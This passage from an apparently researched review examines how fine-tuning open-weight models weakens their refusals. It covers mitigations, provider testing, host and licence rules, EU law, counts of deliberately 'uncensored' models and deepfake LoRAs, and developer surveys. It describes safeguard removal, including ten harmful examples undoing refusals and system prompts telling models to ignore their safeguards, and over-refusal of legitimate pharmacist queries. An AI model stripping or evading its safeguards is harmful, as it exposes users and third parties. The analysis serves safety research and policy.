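The scoring raises a larger doubt. Three language models judged every reply by choosing between two labels, and the majority label counted. Random labels would have been unanimous 25% of the time, and these judges were unanimous on 22.4% of the patched models' replies. The small Llama models gained 8.5 points by majority vote, but they gained 12.1 by the largest judge's labels alone and lost 0.1 by those of either other judge. The small Qwen models gained 3.5 points by majority vote but lost 3.0 by the largest judge's labels. These single-judge figures leave out three models with unstable scores, but the direction of the result clearly depends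 on the judge. Only the 27-billion-parameter models improved according to all three judges.

Han and Takahashi also applied two earlier methods to the eight Llama models. RESTA raised the safety score by 5.9 points and slightly reduced over-refusal. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal values while it runs, raised the safety score by 5.8 points but increased over-refusal by 13.8 points. The mean of all four scores rose by 2.3 points with both RESTA and the new patch. The patch is much smaller than RESTA's full set of weight differences, but on this evidence it isn't clearly better.

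### What developers can use now

The two easiest methods work with any fine-tuning software. The first is to mix safety examples into the training data, which requires only a longer data file, and Bianchi and colleagues have published their examples. The second is to leave the safety prompt out of the training examples and add it only when the model is used. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned with LLaMA-Factory, a free program that many developers already use. Plain merging is also practical, because free tools such as mergekit can average the weights of two models.

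The other methods take more work to apply. DER, Learning without Forgetting and the token-level method of An and colleagues all change the quantity that training minimises, so developers can't apply them with a standard fine-tuning recipe. Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE don't change training, but they need a separate program to compare and replace layers. An and colleagues have released their code. Han and Takahashi have not yet released theirs, and they plan to review their patches for possible misuse before publishing them. Once published, the patches should load in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar add-ons, without special software.

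Adding safety examples to the training data, the oldest method, is therefore also the strongest candidate for a default setting. A training library could add a few hundred of them to every dataset unless the developer opted out. The library's makers would have to choose which requests the model should refuse, and their choice would be wrong for some products. For example, a poisons reference for pharmacists might start refusing the questions it was built to answer. Adding harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones could reduce that problem, as could letting developers replace the examples with their own.

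Developers would still need to test the result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that there is no reliable way to certify that a model has stayed safe after fine-tuning, merging or compression. It recommends running the same set of safety and task tests after every update. Maya would need to keep her paired questions about painkillers and put them to each new version of the chatbot, including any she has just patched.

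## The case for relying on providers, hosts and law instead

Nobody requires Maya to retest her chatbot after an update. Guides, filters and safer training methods protect people only when developers choose to use them, and the developers whose models do the most harm are the least likely to do so.

Image abuse is the clearest example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Guidance does not stop people who build models for this purpose.

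For well-meaning developers, by contrast, the problem is that precautions take up their own time, while other people suffer most of the harm when they skip them. If Maya spends a week writing and running tests, her company loses a week of work. If she publishes the model untested and a copy recommends a lethal dose to a stranger, the stranger may never find out who trained it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, doubt that voluntary guidance would spread widely among so many developers, many of whom have few resources.

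Supporters of this view would therefore put more of the responsibility on providers, which control the model before release; on hosts, which control the main distribution channel; and on courts and regulators, which can penalise people who ignore advice.

### What providers can do before release

The most thorough precaution is to keep dangerous information out of the training data. Fine-tuning can bring out information that a model has only been trained not to give, but there is much less to bring out if the relevant material was never in the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, and this reduction has survived later retraining better than most other safeguards. One filtering system used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

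Filtering works better against some harms than others. It has given little lasting protection against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on specialised facts. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it may be impossible to remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need. OpenAI's researchers also found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Even when filtering removes a model's knowledge of biological threats, the model can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook or paper that contains the answer.

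Providers can also try to make safeguards harder to undo. In one approach, the provider simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Researchers who propose these methods often report that the safeguards withstand extensive retraining, but outside teams have usually broken them with far less. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious. It is unclear whether anyone can make it laborious enough to matter, since even a long retraining run can be cheap.

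A cautious provider will therefore want to know what its model could do with no safeguards left. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company tried to measure this for gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately trained it to solve hacking challenges. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models of the time. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

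This kind of test suits open models because the result doesn't depend on whether refusals survive. It can still underestimate the danger, because people may find better ways to train the model or connect it to better tools after its release, when the provider can no longer withdraw it. The test is also rare. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose provider had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

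The AI company Thinking Machines has since reported a similar study of its open-weight model Inkling in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026). The company ran its own tests, which included harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested early versions for general misuse, treatment of vulnerable users, dangerous technical abilities, and behaviour such as sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

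If every provider applies that standard and compares its model with those already available, the total risk can keep growing even though each release adds only a little. Thinking Machines accepts that this comparison is not enough on its own, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

For more capable models, the company proposes staged release. A provider could first offer the model through a service it monitors, then let customers fine-tune it on the provider's own computers, and give vetted security researchers access so they can prepare defences. Hosted fine-tuning would let the provider see how ordinary customers' data affected refusals while it could still change the model. The provider would publish the weights, the one step it cannot reverse, only if the evidence from the earlier stages supported doing so.

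### What hosts can require

After release, hosts are in the best position to act on derived models. They can remove models that break their rules, make people accept conditions before downloading, and refuse uploads that lack basic documentation. Chae and colleagues favour all three measures, including restrictions on models repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

Some of this is practical because downloads are concentrated. About 44,000 models, a small fraction of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly all downloads, though that is still a lot for a host to examine. The plan's weakness is that a model with a few hundred downloads can do serious harm if its users want to abuse someone.

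Casper and colleagues note that hosts already struggle to find and remove models that violate their policies. An uploader can give a model an innocent name and leave its model card blank, and running tests on thousands of models is expensive. Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help a host identify untagged copies or derivatives of a model it had restricted.

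Gates, which require users to accept conditions or share information before downloading a model, have a narrower reach. Longpre and colleagues found that gated models accounted for 3.6% of downloads in 2025. A gate also controls access to only one copy of a model, so anyone who gets that copy can upload a converted version elsewhere without a gate.

Requiring documentation would deal more directly with careless developers. Few of the derived models in Han and Takahashi's census came with documentation of any safety measures. A host could decline to list a derived model until its maker named the parent model and reported the results of a safety test. Some people would invent the results, but an honest developer like Maya would have to run the test before publishing, and would learn about any damage in time to repair it.

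### Licences and acceptable use policies

Providers can also try to control later use through contracts. An acceptable use policy might forbid developers from building weapons or removing safeguards, but it binds them only if they agreed to it or had adequate notice. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without drawing users' attention to them. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, only 21.2% had a model card that mentioned such a policy.

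A policy can also conflict with the licence. In the same sample, 61.4% of models used permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. These were written for software and give anyone broad permission to use, change and redistribute the work. If a provider releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate policy that forbids its use in surveillance, a surveillance company could reply that the licence already permits this use. The Apache licence also lists all its conditions for redistribution, so a court would have little room to add another. Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override the policy.

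This problem affects Qwen, the model family that developers adapt most. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, most of them licensed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither their licences nor their model cards mention it.

Providers can put use restrictions in the licence itself, as Meta does with Llama. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models, with a use policy attached. Such a licence would not count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which rules out restrictions on particular fields of use. EU law is more permissive, since the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models accept proportionate safety restrictions in a free and open-source licence and allow providers to verify users' identities.

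Even a carefully written licence may be hard to enforce. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which protects human authorship, and courts have not settled whether it covers weights produced by a training program. The provider would also have to discover the violation, and it cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. A clear licence term may be most useful to hosts, by giving them an uncontroversial reason to take a model down.

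### Legal duties for people who modify models

Legislation can bind developers regardless of what their licence permits. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating downstream developers directly, making providers responsible for reducing the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

Regulating developers who adapt models would let an authority act against those who remove safeguards that the provider was legally required to build. Without such regulation, these developers can defeat the purpose of the provider's duties. Regulating providers involves far fewer companies, most of which have more money and expertise. But many of the measures a law might require of them, such as screening customers or monitoring use, are impractical once the weights are public. Strict duties could also lead providers to forbid modification altogether.

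Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and requiring providers to consider likely modifications when they assess risk. They would add duties for some downstream developers only if evidence of harm accumulated. Those duties would apply to developers who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the change could create unacceptable risk. They would have to register with an authority and show that they had kept the risk acceptable.

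A developer who never tests a model may not know that its safeguards have weakened, so the rule could reward ignorance. Williams and colleagues partly deal with this by counting an explicit warning from the provider as a reason to suspect unacceptable risk. The wording of a provider's guide would then have legal consequences.

#### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act already places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission treats someone who modifies such a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As an indicative test, it compares the number of calculations used in training, known as compute:

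compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Suppose the model Maya adapts was originally trained on 10 trillion tokens. She would need about 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold by fine-tuning all its weights. If her 5,000 exchanges average 300 tokens and she trains on them three times, she uses 4.5 million tokens, about 1/740,000 of that amount.

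Deliberately removing a model's safeguards would fall below the threshold just as easily. Qi and colleagues greatly weakened Llama 2's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples. The European Commission's test measures how much training a developer has done, which is a poor guide to how much safety the model has lost. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning brings no provider duties and that the guidelines are not legally binding; the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

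A developer who did cross the threshold would mainly have to document the changes and the new training data. The duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act also exempts providers of other free and open-source models from giving technical documentation to the companies that build on them. Providers of many smaller open models can therefore choose whether to share the information Maya needs.

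Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order corrective measures, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). Downstream companies can also report model providers to the Commission through a new channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

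#### Rules based on harm

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the compute threshold with a check on whether a modification introduces or increases risk. They also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability law, which could require them to pay for harm caused by defects. Small companies would get simpler compliance procedures but remain liable.

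Their practical method for assigning blame is to have an investigator keep a copy of the original model and give it the prompt that produced the harmful answer. If the original refuses and Maya's version supplies a lethal dose, her changes are the likely cause. The investigator would need to repeat the prompt several times, since a model can refuse once and comply the next time. Liability spares legislators from having to predict every dangerous modification, but Williams and colleagues point out that victims often lack the information to prove carelessness and that case law develops slowly.

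A new EU ban addresses image abuse more directly. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that it also covers systems put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such material. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, this second part applies where the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The ban applies regardless of the amount of compute used, so it can cover a system built on a model modified with little compute. It is less certain whether it applies to someone who uploads only the weights, because the ban concerns complete AI systems.

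While lawmakers were negotiating the ban, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that it could punish open-source providers for misuse by others, even if the providers had taken appropriate precautions. The reference to reasonable measures should protect some providers, but regulators and courts will have to decide what is reasonable. When the European Parliament voted on the ban in June, Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that it was still uncertain how authorities would enforce it.

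### Costs, evasion and the need for guidance

Legal duties could most hurt developers who cause little harm. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over many products, but Maya's two-person company might abandon the chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn that this burden could strengthen the largest firms, and that small developers may ignore the rules if they cannot afford to comply or think nobody will check. A narrower rule would reduce the burden but address less of the risk.

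Rules are hardest to enforce against the people it is most important to regulate. Many popular models come from individuals with no declared affiliation, and a regulator may not know their names or what countries they are in. The AI Act's definition of placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives a model away may fall outside the definition.

Restrictions on one model may also lead people to use another. Since 2024 developers have largely moved from Llama, which Meta gates, to the permissively licensed Qwen. Alibaba also released strong Qwen models in many convenient sizes, so developers may not have moved to avoid Meta's rules. But the shift shows that they can change model families within two years, and someone looking for a model without safeguards needs only one that is good enough.

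Supporters of regulation can answer that some displacement is tolerable. If a host removes an abusive model and half its users never find a replacement, the removal has still helped. Safeguards that take a skilled person a day to undo help in the same way, because many people would give up. Neither argument holds well for a determined expert, or when one person can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

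People who have a legal duty also need to know how to comply with it. A law that required Maya to preserve her model's refusals would be unfair if nobody could tell her which tests to run or what result was acceptable. Casper and colleagues note that the field has no standard procedure for testing models against tampering, so even large providers would have trouble proving compliance. Williams and colleagues see voluntary guidance as a way to try out requirements before making them compulsory, and suggest that courts might use official guidance to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Regulation may therefore need guides and tools to work, even if they achieve little by themselves.

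### The facts that would decide between the views

The disagreement depends partly on why unsafe derived models exist. If most of their users run models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, better guidance can address only a small part of the problem. Guidance and safer defaults could do much more if most users run models that lost their safeguards by accident.

Guidance also works only if developers who learn about the danger change what they do. The best evidence would come from warning some developers but not others, then testing the models both groups release. If the warning made little difference but developers left protective settings on, that would favour building safety into the tools. If they ignored the warning and turned the settings off because of the cost, the case for compulsory duties would be stronger.

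The important measure of restrictions by hosts and governments is total harmful use across all models and hosts, because a fall on one site could mean that people stopped or that they went elsewhere. To tell which, researchers would need to follow the same kinds of model across several sites before and after a rule changed.

How often modification makes harm possible also matters. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm caused by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce", partly because news reports rarely identify the underlying model or establish whether anyone had modified it. Investigators could test the original and modified models on the requests involved in real incidents, as Hacker and Holweg propose for liability cases. If the originals usually gave the same help, preserving their refusals would prevent little harm, and providers would have more reason to focus on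 what a model knows before they release it.

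## How much unsafe adaptation is deliberate

The choice between the three views depends partly on how many unsafe models come from deliberate removal and how many from accidents. Several research teams have counted the deliberate ones, which are fairly easy to find because their makers tend to advertise them. Nobody has made a comparable count of the accidental ones. Their makers often don't know anything went wrong, so researchers can find them only by testing models one by one.

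### Language models with their safeguards removed

In September 2026, the AI security company 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. The company found 3,471 models on Hugging Face that someone had altered to remove their safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies of these models, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. It classed 411 of these applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

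To find the models, the researchers searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest missing safeguards and 12 that do so only in some contexts. They also went through everything 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected 30.3% of them as false matches and sorted the rest into originals, copies, merged models and harmful datasets.

Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgements, so 10a Labs cannot say what share of the 3,471 models belong in the count. It also cannot say how many others the search missed. A keyword search will miss a model with a bland name and an empty model card, and this one did not cover private collections or other hosts.

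The 25% figure is a share of applications, not of models or users, and the classification had no category for harmless applications. The ambiguous group could include both a scammer's chatbot and a tool that summarises police reports. General chatbots made up 37% of applications, security tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. Most of the applications probably have few users, since the 1,643 had an average of about seven GitHub stars each (stars are similar to bookmarks), or about 11,600 in total.

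Other researchers have reached quite different totals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 "uncensored" models. They started with 1,218 models they had already labelled and extended the labels to related models, such as those with the same parent or training dataset. All 84 of the results they checked at random were uncensored, so the method probably makes few false identifications. But they counted any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any to remove. One was the original Mistral-7B, which its provider released without safety training and which had over 19 million downloads.

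A third count, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), covers 8,608 Hugging Face repositories. According to 10a Labs, the modified models in that study complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so makers' claims to have removed safeguards are not always accurate.

The originals, copies and merged models found by 10a Labs add up to 12,182, or about 0.4% of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. This suggests that deliberate removal is a small part of what people do with open models. It could still be a large part of unsafe adaptation, because most of the other models may be safe.

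### Why people want these models

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run open models themselves. Members' reasons for choosing open models included avoiding what they saw as censorship, privacy, the wish to experiment, and reliability, since a company cannot withdraw or change a model that is already on someone's computer. The study looked for the range of motives and did not measure how common each was.

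An NPR report carried by WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), describes both harmful and legitimate uses of altered models. Some people used them to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. As a legitimate use, police might simulate terrorist attacks with such models. The developer of one program for removing safeguards objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. These anecdotes do not show how common each use is.

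### Image models of real people

Intent is much clearer when someone trains an image model to depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Most were LoRA add-ons, and many were named after the person they depicted. Some of those people were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

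The models came from 2,804 accounts. Almost half had shared only one model, while a single account had uploaded 975. Removing a few prolific accounts would therefore remove many models, but it would leave a large number of occasional uploaders.

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 of the more widely used versions of two image-model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these versions (14%) were for making images of real people, and 96% of those depicted women. The researchers found no sign that the people depicted had consented.

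The number of these models intended for sexual images is harder to determine. Among the celebrity models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" but only 0.2% had the tag "nude". Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and could not count the images others had made. Their figures predate Civitai's promise in May 2025 to remove all models depicting real people, which they welcomed in an update to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025).

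### Ordinary models that became less safe

Laboratory experiments have shown that harmless training data can weaken refusals, but not how often this happens to the models people publish. The same three Oxford researchers looked at this in an older and much smaller study, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024). They tested 12 popular models that Hugging Face users had adapted from the official chat versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and an automatic classifier judged whether each reply was hateful. The table shows half of the results.

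| Original model | Adaptation | Toxic replies, original | Toxic replies, adapted | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safeguards removed | 6.3% | 10.0% | 1,257 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Safeguards removed | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1,187 |
| Phi-3-mini | Further preference training | 3.5% | 10.0% | 3,082 |
| Gemma-2B | Customer support | 1.1% | 2.4% | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 4.1% | 5.5% | 41,263 |
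| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 4.1% | 4.0% | 8,293 |

Two of the 12 models were openly intended to refuse less. Among the other ten, toxicity rose in six and fell in four, though several of the changes were tiny. The adapted Phi-3 model was as toxic as the Llama model whose maker had removed its safeguards, while the altered Gemma model's toxicity barely changed. Removing safeguards need not raise toxicity, because a model can agree to help with a crime without using hateful language. None of the 12 came with published safety test results, so users could not tell which had changed.

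More recent tests also found some medical models safer than their general-purpose counterparts and others less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often, which is no better than chance. Those in the UltraMedical family were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3 was less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics, two medical models made from Qwen3 were less safe than their parents. The smaller scored 4.50 against its parent's 5.60, and the larger 4.85 against 6.40.

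Large companies can cause the same problem. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that it had trained to reason like its own R1 model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found DeepSeek's version less safe than the original Llama on all four of their main tests. The largest drop was on requests to run harmful code, where the share of safe responses fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. They suggest the training may have inadvertently weakened Llama's safeguards.

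Test scores alone can't show whether a developer made a model less safe by accident or on purpose. In Han and Takahashi's audit, a model adapted to operate other software lost about three times as much safety as the one whose developer had tried to remove its refusals.

### Why nobody can calculate the deliberate share

Let D be the number of models that people have deliberately made unsafe, N the number of other derived models, and q the share of those that have become unsafe by accident. Then

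deliberate share = D / (D + qN)

10a Labs found 3,471 originals, which can serve as D. If there are 200,000 other derived language models and 1% of them became unsafe by accident (q = 1%), deliberate removal would account for 63% of unsafe models. Its share would be 15% if q were 10%, and about 5% if q were 30%. Nothing published so far narrows q enough to choose between these answers. The toxicity and medical studies used small samples that were not drawn at random from all derived models. The value of q also depends on how much worse a model must get before it counts as unsafe. For example, the rise from 3.5% to 3.9% in toxic replies from another of the Phi-3 models seems too small to count.

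Better estimates of D and q would still only count models. The harm a model does depends on how many people use it, what they ask, and how much its answers add to what they could get elsewhere. Use is very uneven. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of publishers of modified models accounted for over 60% of the downloads. In the toxicity study, the Chinese version of Llama had more than 600 times as many monthly downloads as the customer-support model. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one downloaded copy may serve thousands of customers while another is never used.

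Private use of unsafe models is mostly invisible, whether they were made unsafe deliberately or by accident. Criminals can share altered models in closed groups, and a company that fine-tunes a model for its own chatbot usually has no reason to publish the weights. The public record may overstate the deliberate share, because people who remove safeguards often want others to find the result. It could also understate that share if the most dangerous models never reach a public site.

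SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, provides rare data on models that people run themselves. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 computers running open models that anyone could reach over the internet. At least 201 of them used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. Carrier Management (2026) reports a broader measure from the same research. The researchers could see the instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm.

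Neither figure measures deliberate adaptation. The instructions were in the system prompt, so the model's weights may have been unchanged. People who leave their computers open to the internet are also unlikely to be typical, and they probably don't include careful criminals.

A better estimate would start with a random sample of derived models, weighted by downloads. Researchers would test each model against its parent and look separately for evidence of what its maker intended. This would cover public models reasonably well, but researchers would need companies to give them access to private ones.

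### Which harms come from which group

Some harms, such as those from image models trained on photographs of a classmate, come almost entirely from deliberate adaptation. The same is probably true of most scams and malware written with altered models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

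Accidental degradation is more likely to hurt people who never wanted an unsafe model. A patient might get a dangerous dose from Maya's chatbot, or a distressed teenager might get encouragement to self-harm from a homework helper. These people trust the product and have no reason to suspect that its model has changed. The evidence for this danger so far comes from test prompts, not from records of injured patients or pupils.

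People who want help with a crime have little reason to look for a model that lost its safeguards by accident when they can choose from thousands advertised as having none. So preserving refusals in ordinary fine-tuned models would probably do little to stop them.

The two groups also overlap. After someone deliberately removes a model's safeguards, a careless developer might choose that model for an ordinary product because it refuses fewer customers, without thinking about what else it will answer. Some of the 1,232 ambiguous applications may have been built this way, and a clear warning on the model's page could still change what their developers do.

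## Whether developers follow guidance and use the tools

A warning on a model's page can only influence developers if someone writes it. Hugging Face gives people who upload models a template for this page, called a model card, with headings for risks and limitations and instructions for filling it in. These cards are the largest record of whether developers follow guidance. They also show how much the next developer can find out when choosing a model to adapt.

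### What reaches developers

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a model card. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards and a limitations section in 17.4%. Limitations sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, at 39%.

By July 2024 the number of cards had grown fourteenfold. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, searched about 450,000 of them and found that 14% had a section on risks. They report that 96% of those sections had the same text as another card. Most of the repetition came from developers leaving the template unfilled. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52,983 of the 64,116 risk sections still contained the template's request for information. Others only referred readers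 to a different card. That left 9,668 cards, or 2.1% of the total, with real information about risks, and there were about 2,700 distinct texts among them.

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of model cards with real information about risks fell from at least 13% to 2.1%. The share with any risk section fell only from 17% to 14%, but most of those sections had real content in 2022 and few did in 2024. The number of informative cards roughly doubled, while the total number of cards grew much faster. Rao and colleagues suggest that makers of derived models often reuse the original model's text. The reused text may include a useful warning about biased data, but any safety results in it will be out of date.

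Chae and colleagues' result seems much more encouraging, since they report that 75.2% of their 500 models had cards with "safety-specific fields". Part of the difference comes from their choice of popular models, many from large companies. The rest probably comes from how they counted, by searching for words from a long list that includes "bias" and "weapon" but also "capabilities", "environment" and "availability". A card that praises a model's multilingual capabilities contains a listed word even if it mentions no danger. The word "capabilities" probably also explains why 256 of the 500 models count as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

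Their figure for acceptable use policies, 21.2%, is lower because a card had to refer to a particular document to count.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used a stricter test on a smaller sample, grading each topic in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. About 65% of the cards at least mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. Across all the documents reviewed, they found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A search for standard headings would therefore miss some useful material. Searching for single words instead returns a lot of text that isn't useful.

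| Study | Cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111, October 2022 | Section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | 100 most downloaded, October 2022 | Section on limitations | 39.0% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181, July 2024 | Section on risks, limits, bias or misuse | 13.9% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181, July 2024 | Such a section with real content | 2.1% |
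| Mamirov and colleagues | 100, 2025 | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | A word from the safety list | 75.2% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Reference to a use policy | 21.2% |

The safety guidance a developer finds therefore depends on which model they start from. The official cards for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma had some of the most safety-related words in the 2026 sample, while Qwen's had some of the fewest, even though Qwen is now the family that developers adapt most. A developer who starts from someone else's derived model will usually find nothing about safety, as Han and Takahashi's census showed.

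Much of the text that reaches developers is too vague to act on. Rao and colleagues found warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". For *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) read 132 model documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and company websites and found a few good exceptions. NVIDIA's card for PeopleNet, which detects people in photographs, lists testable conditions in which the model may fail, such as dark scenes, objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, and objects more than 20% hidden.

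Only 32% of the documents described uses to avoid, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% explained how the makers had dealt with such problems. Hugging Face's promotion of model cards seemed to have little effect, since the popular models on its site had documents about as complete as those of GitHub projects that never mentioned model cards.

Developers may not read even a good model card. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads in 2022, but a program can download a model's weights without anyone opening its page. The counts show how often help is available at the first of the five steps, where the developer encounters it, and they set an upper limit on how many developers can learn about a model's risks from its card.

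### What developers say they do

Some developers test their models carefully but publish nothing about it, so model cards alone understate how much testing developers do. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They contacted 667 Hugging Face users, of whom 13 were interviewed, and recruited five more people from their own network. They discarded two interviews that gave no useful answers, which left 16. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered a project from choosing a model to maintaining the finished software.

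Gao and colleagues then turned the interviewees' answers into a questionnaire. They recruited 130 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 86 who passed checks of their experience and attention. About half had built one to five products on existing models. Most worked on language software, and 9.3% described a system whose failure could kill someone or do serious damage.

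The respondents said they cared about safety. Of them, 97% rated harmful or private material in fine-tuning data as a very or extremely important issue, 87% said the same of malicious use of their software, and 78% said so of harmful or biased output.

But these answers don't show that developers know harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The interviewees who worried about fine-tuning data were worried about biased, offensive or personal content. None of the eight kinds of concern they and the other interviewees raised was that ordinary training could remove existing safeguards, so the survey never asked about it. Maya could honestly answer "extremely important", remove every patient's name from her 5,000 exchanges, and still publish a chatbot that had lost many of its refusals. The absence of this concern from the interviews fits the view that developers lack this specific knowledge,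 but a survey that asked about it would be much better evidence.

Gao and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how often they followed eight safety practices, as 1 (never), 2 (only when necessary), 3 (regularly) or 4 (as a critical priority).

| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ensuring the quality of the data | 3.25 |
| Following security practices | 3.24 |
| Working with other teams and experts | 3.09 |
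| Testing the model's safety | 3.07 |
| Improving the model in repeated rounds | 3.04 |
| Building a set of safety tests | 3.01 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback about safety | 2.86 |

Documentation and user feedback scored lowest, but the scores are close together and even the lowest is near "regularly". Between 24% and 34% of respondents gave documentation low priority, depending on the type of risk, and 12.8% said they never collected user feedback.

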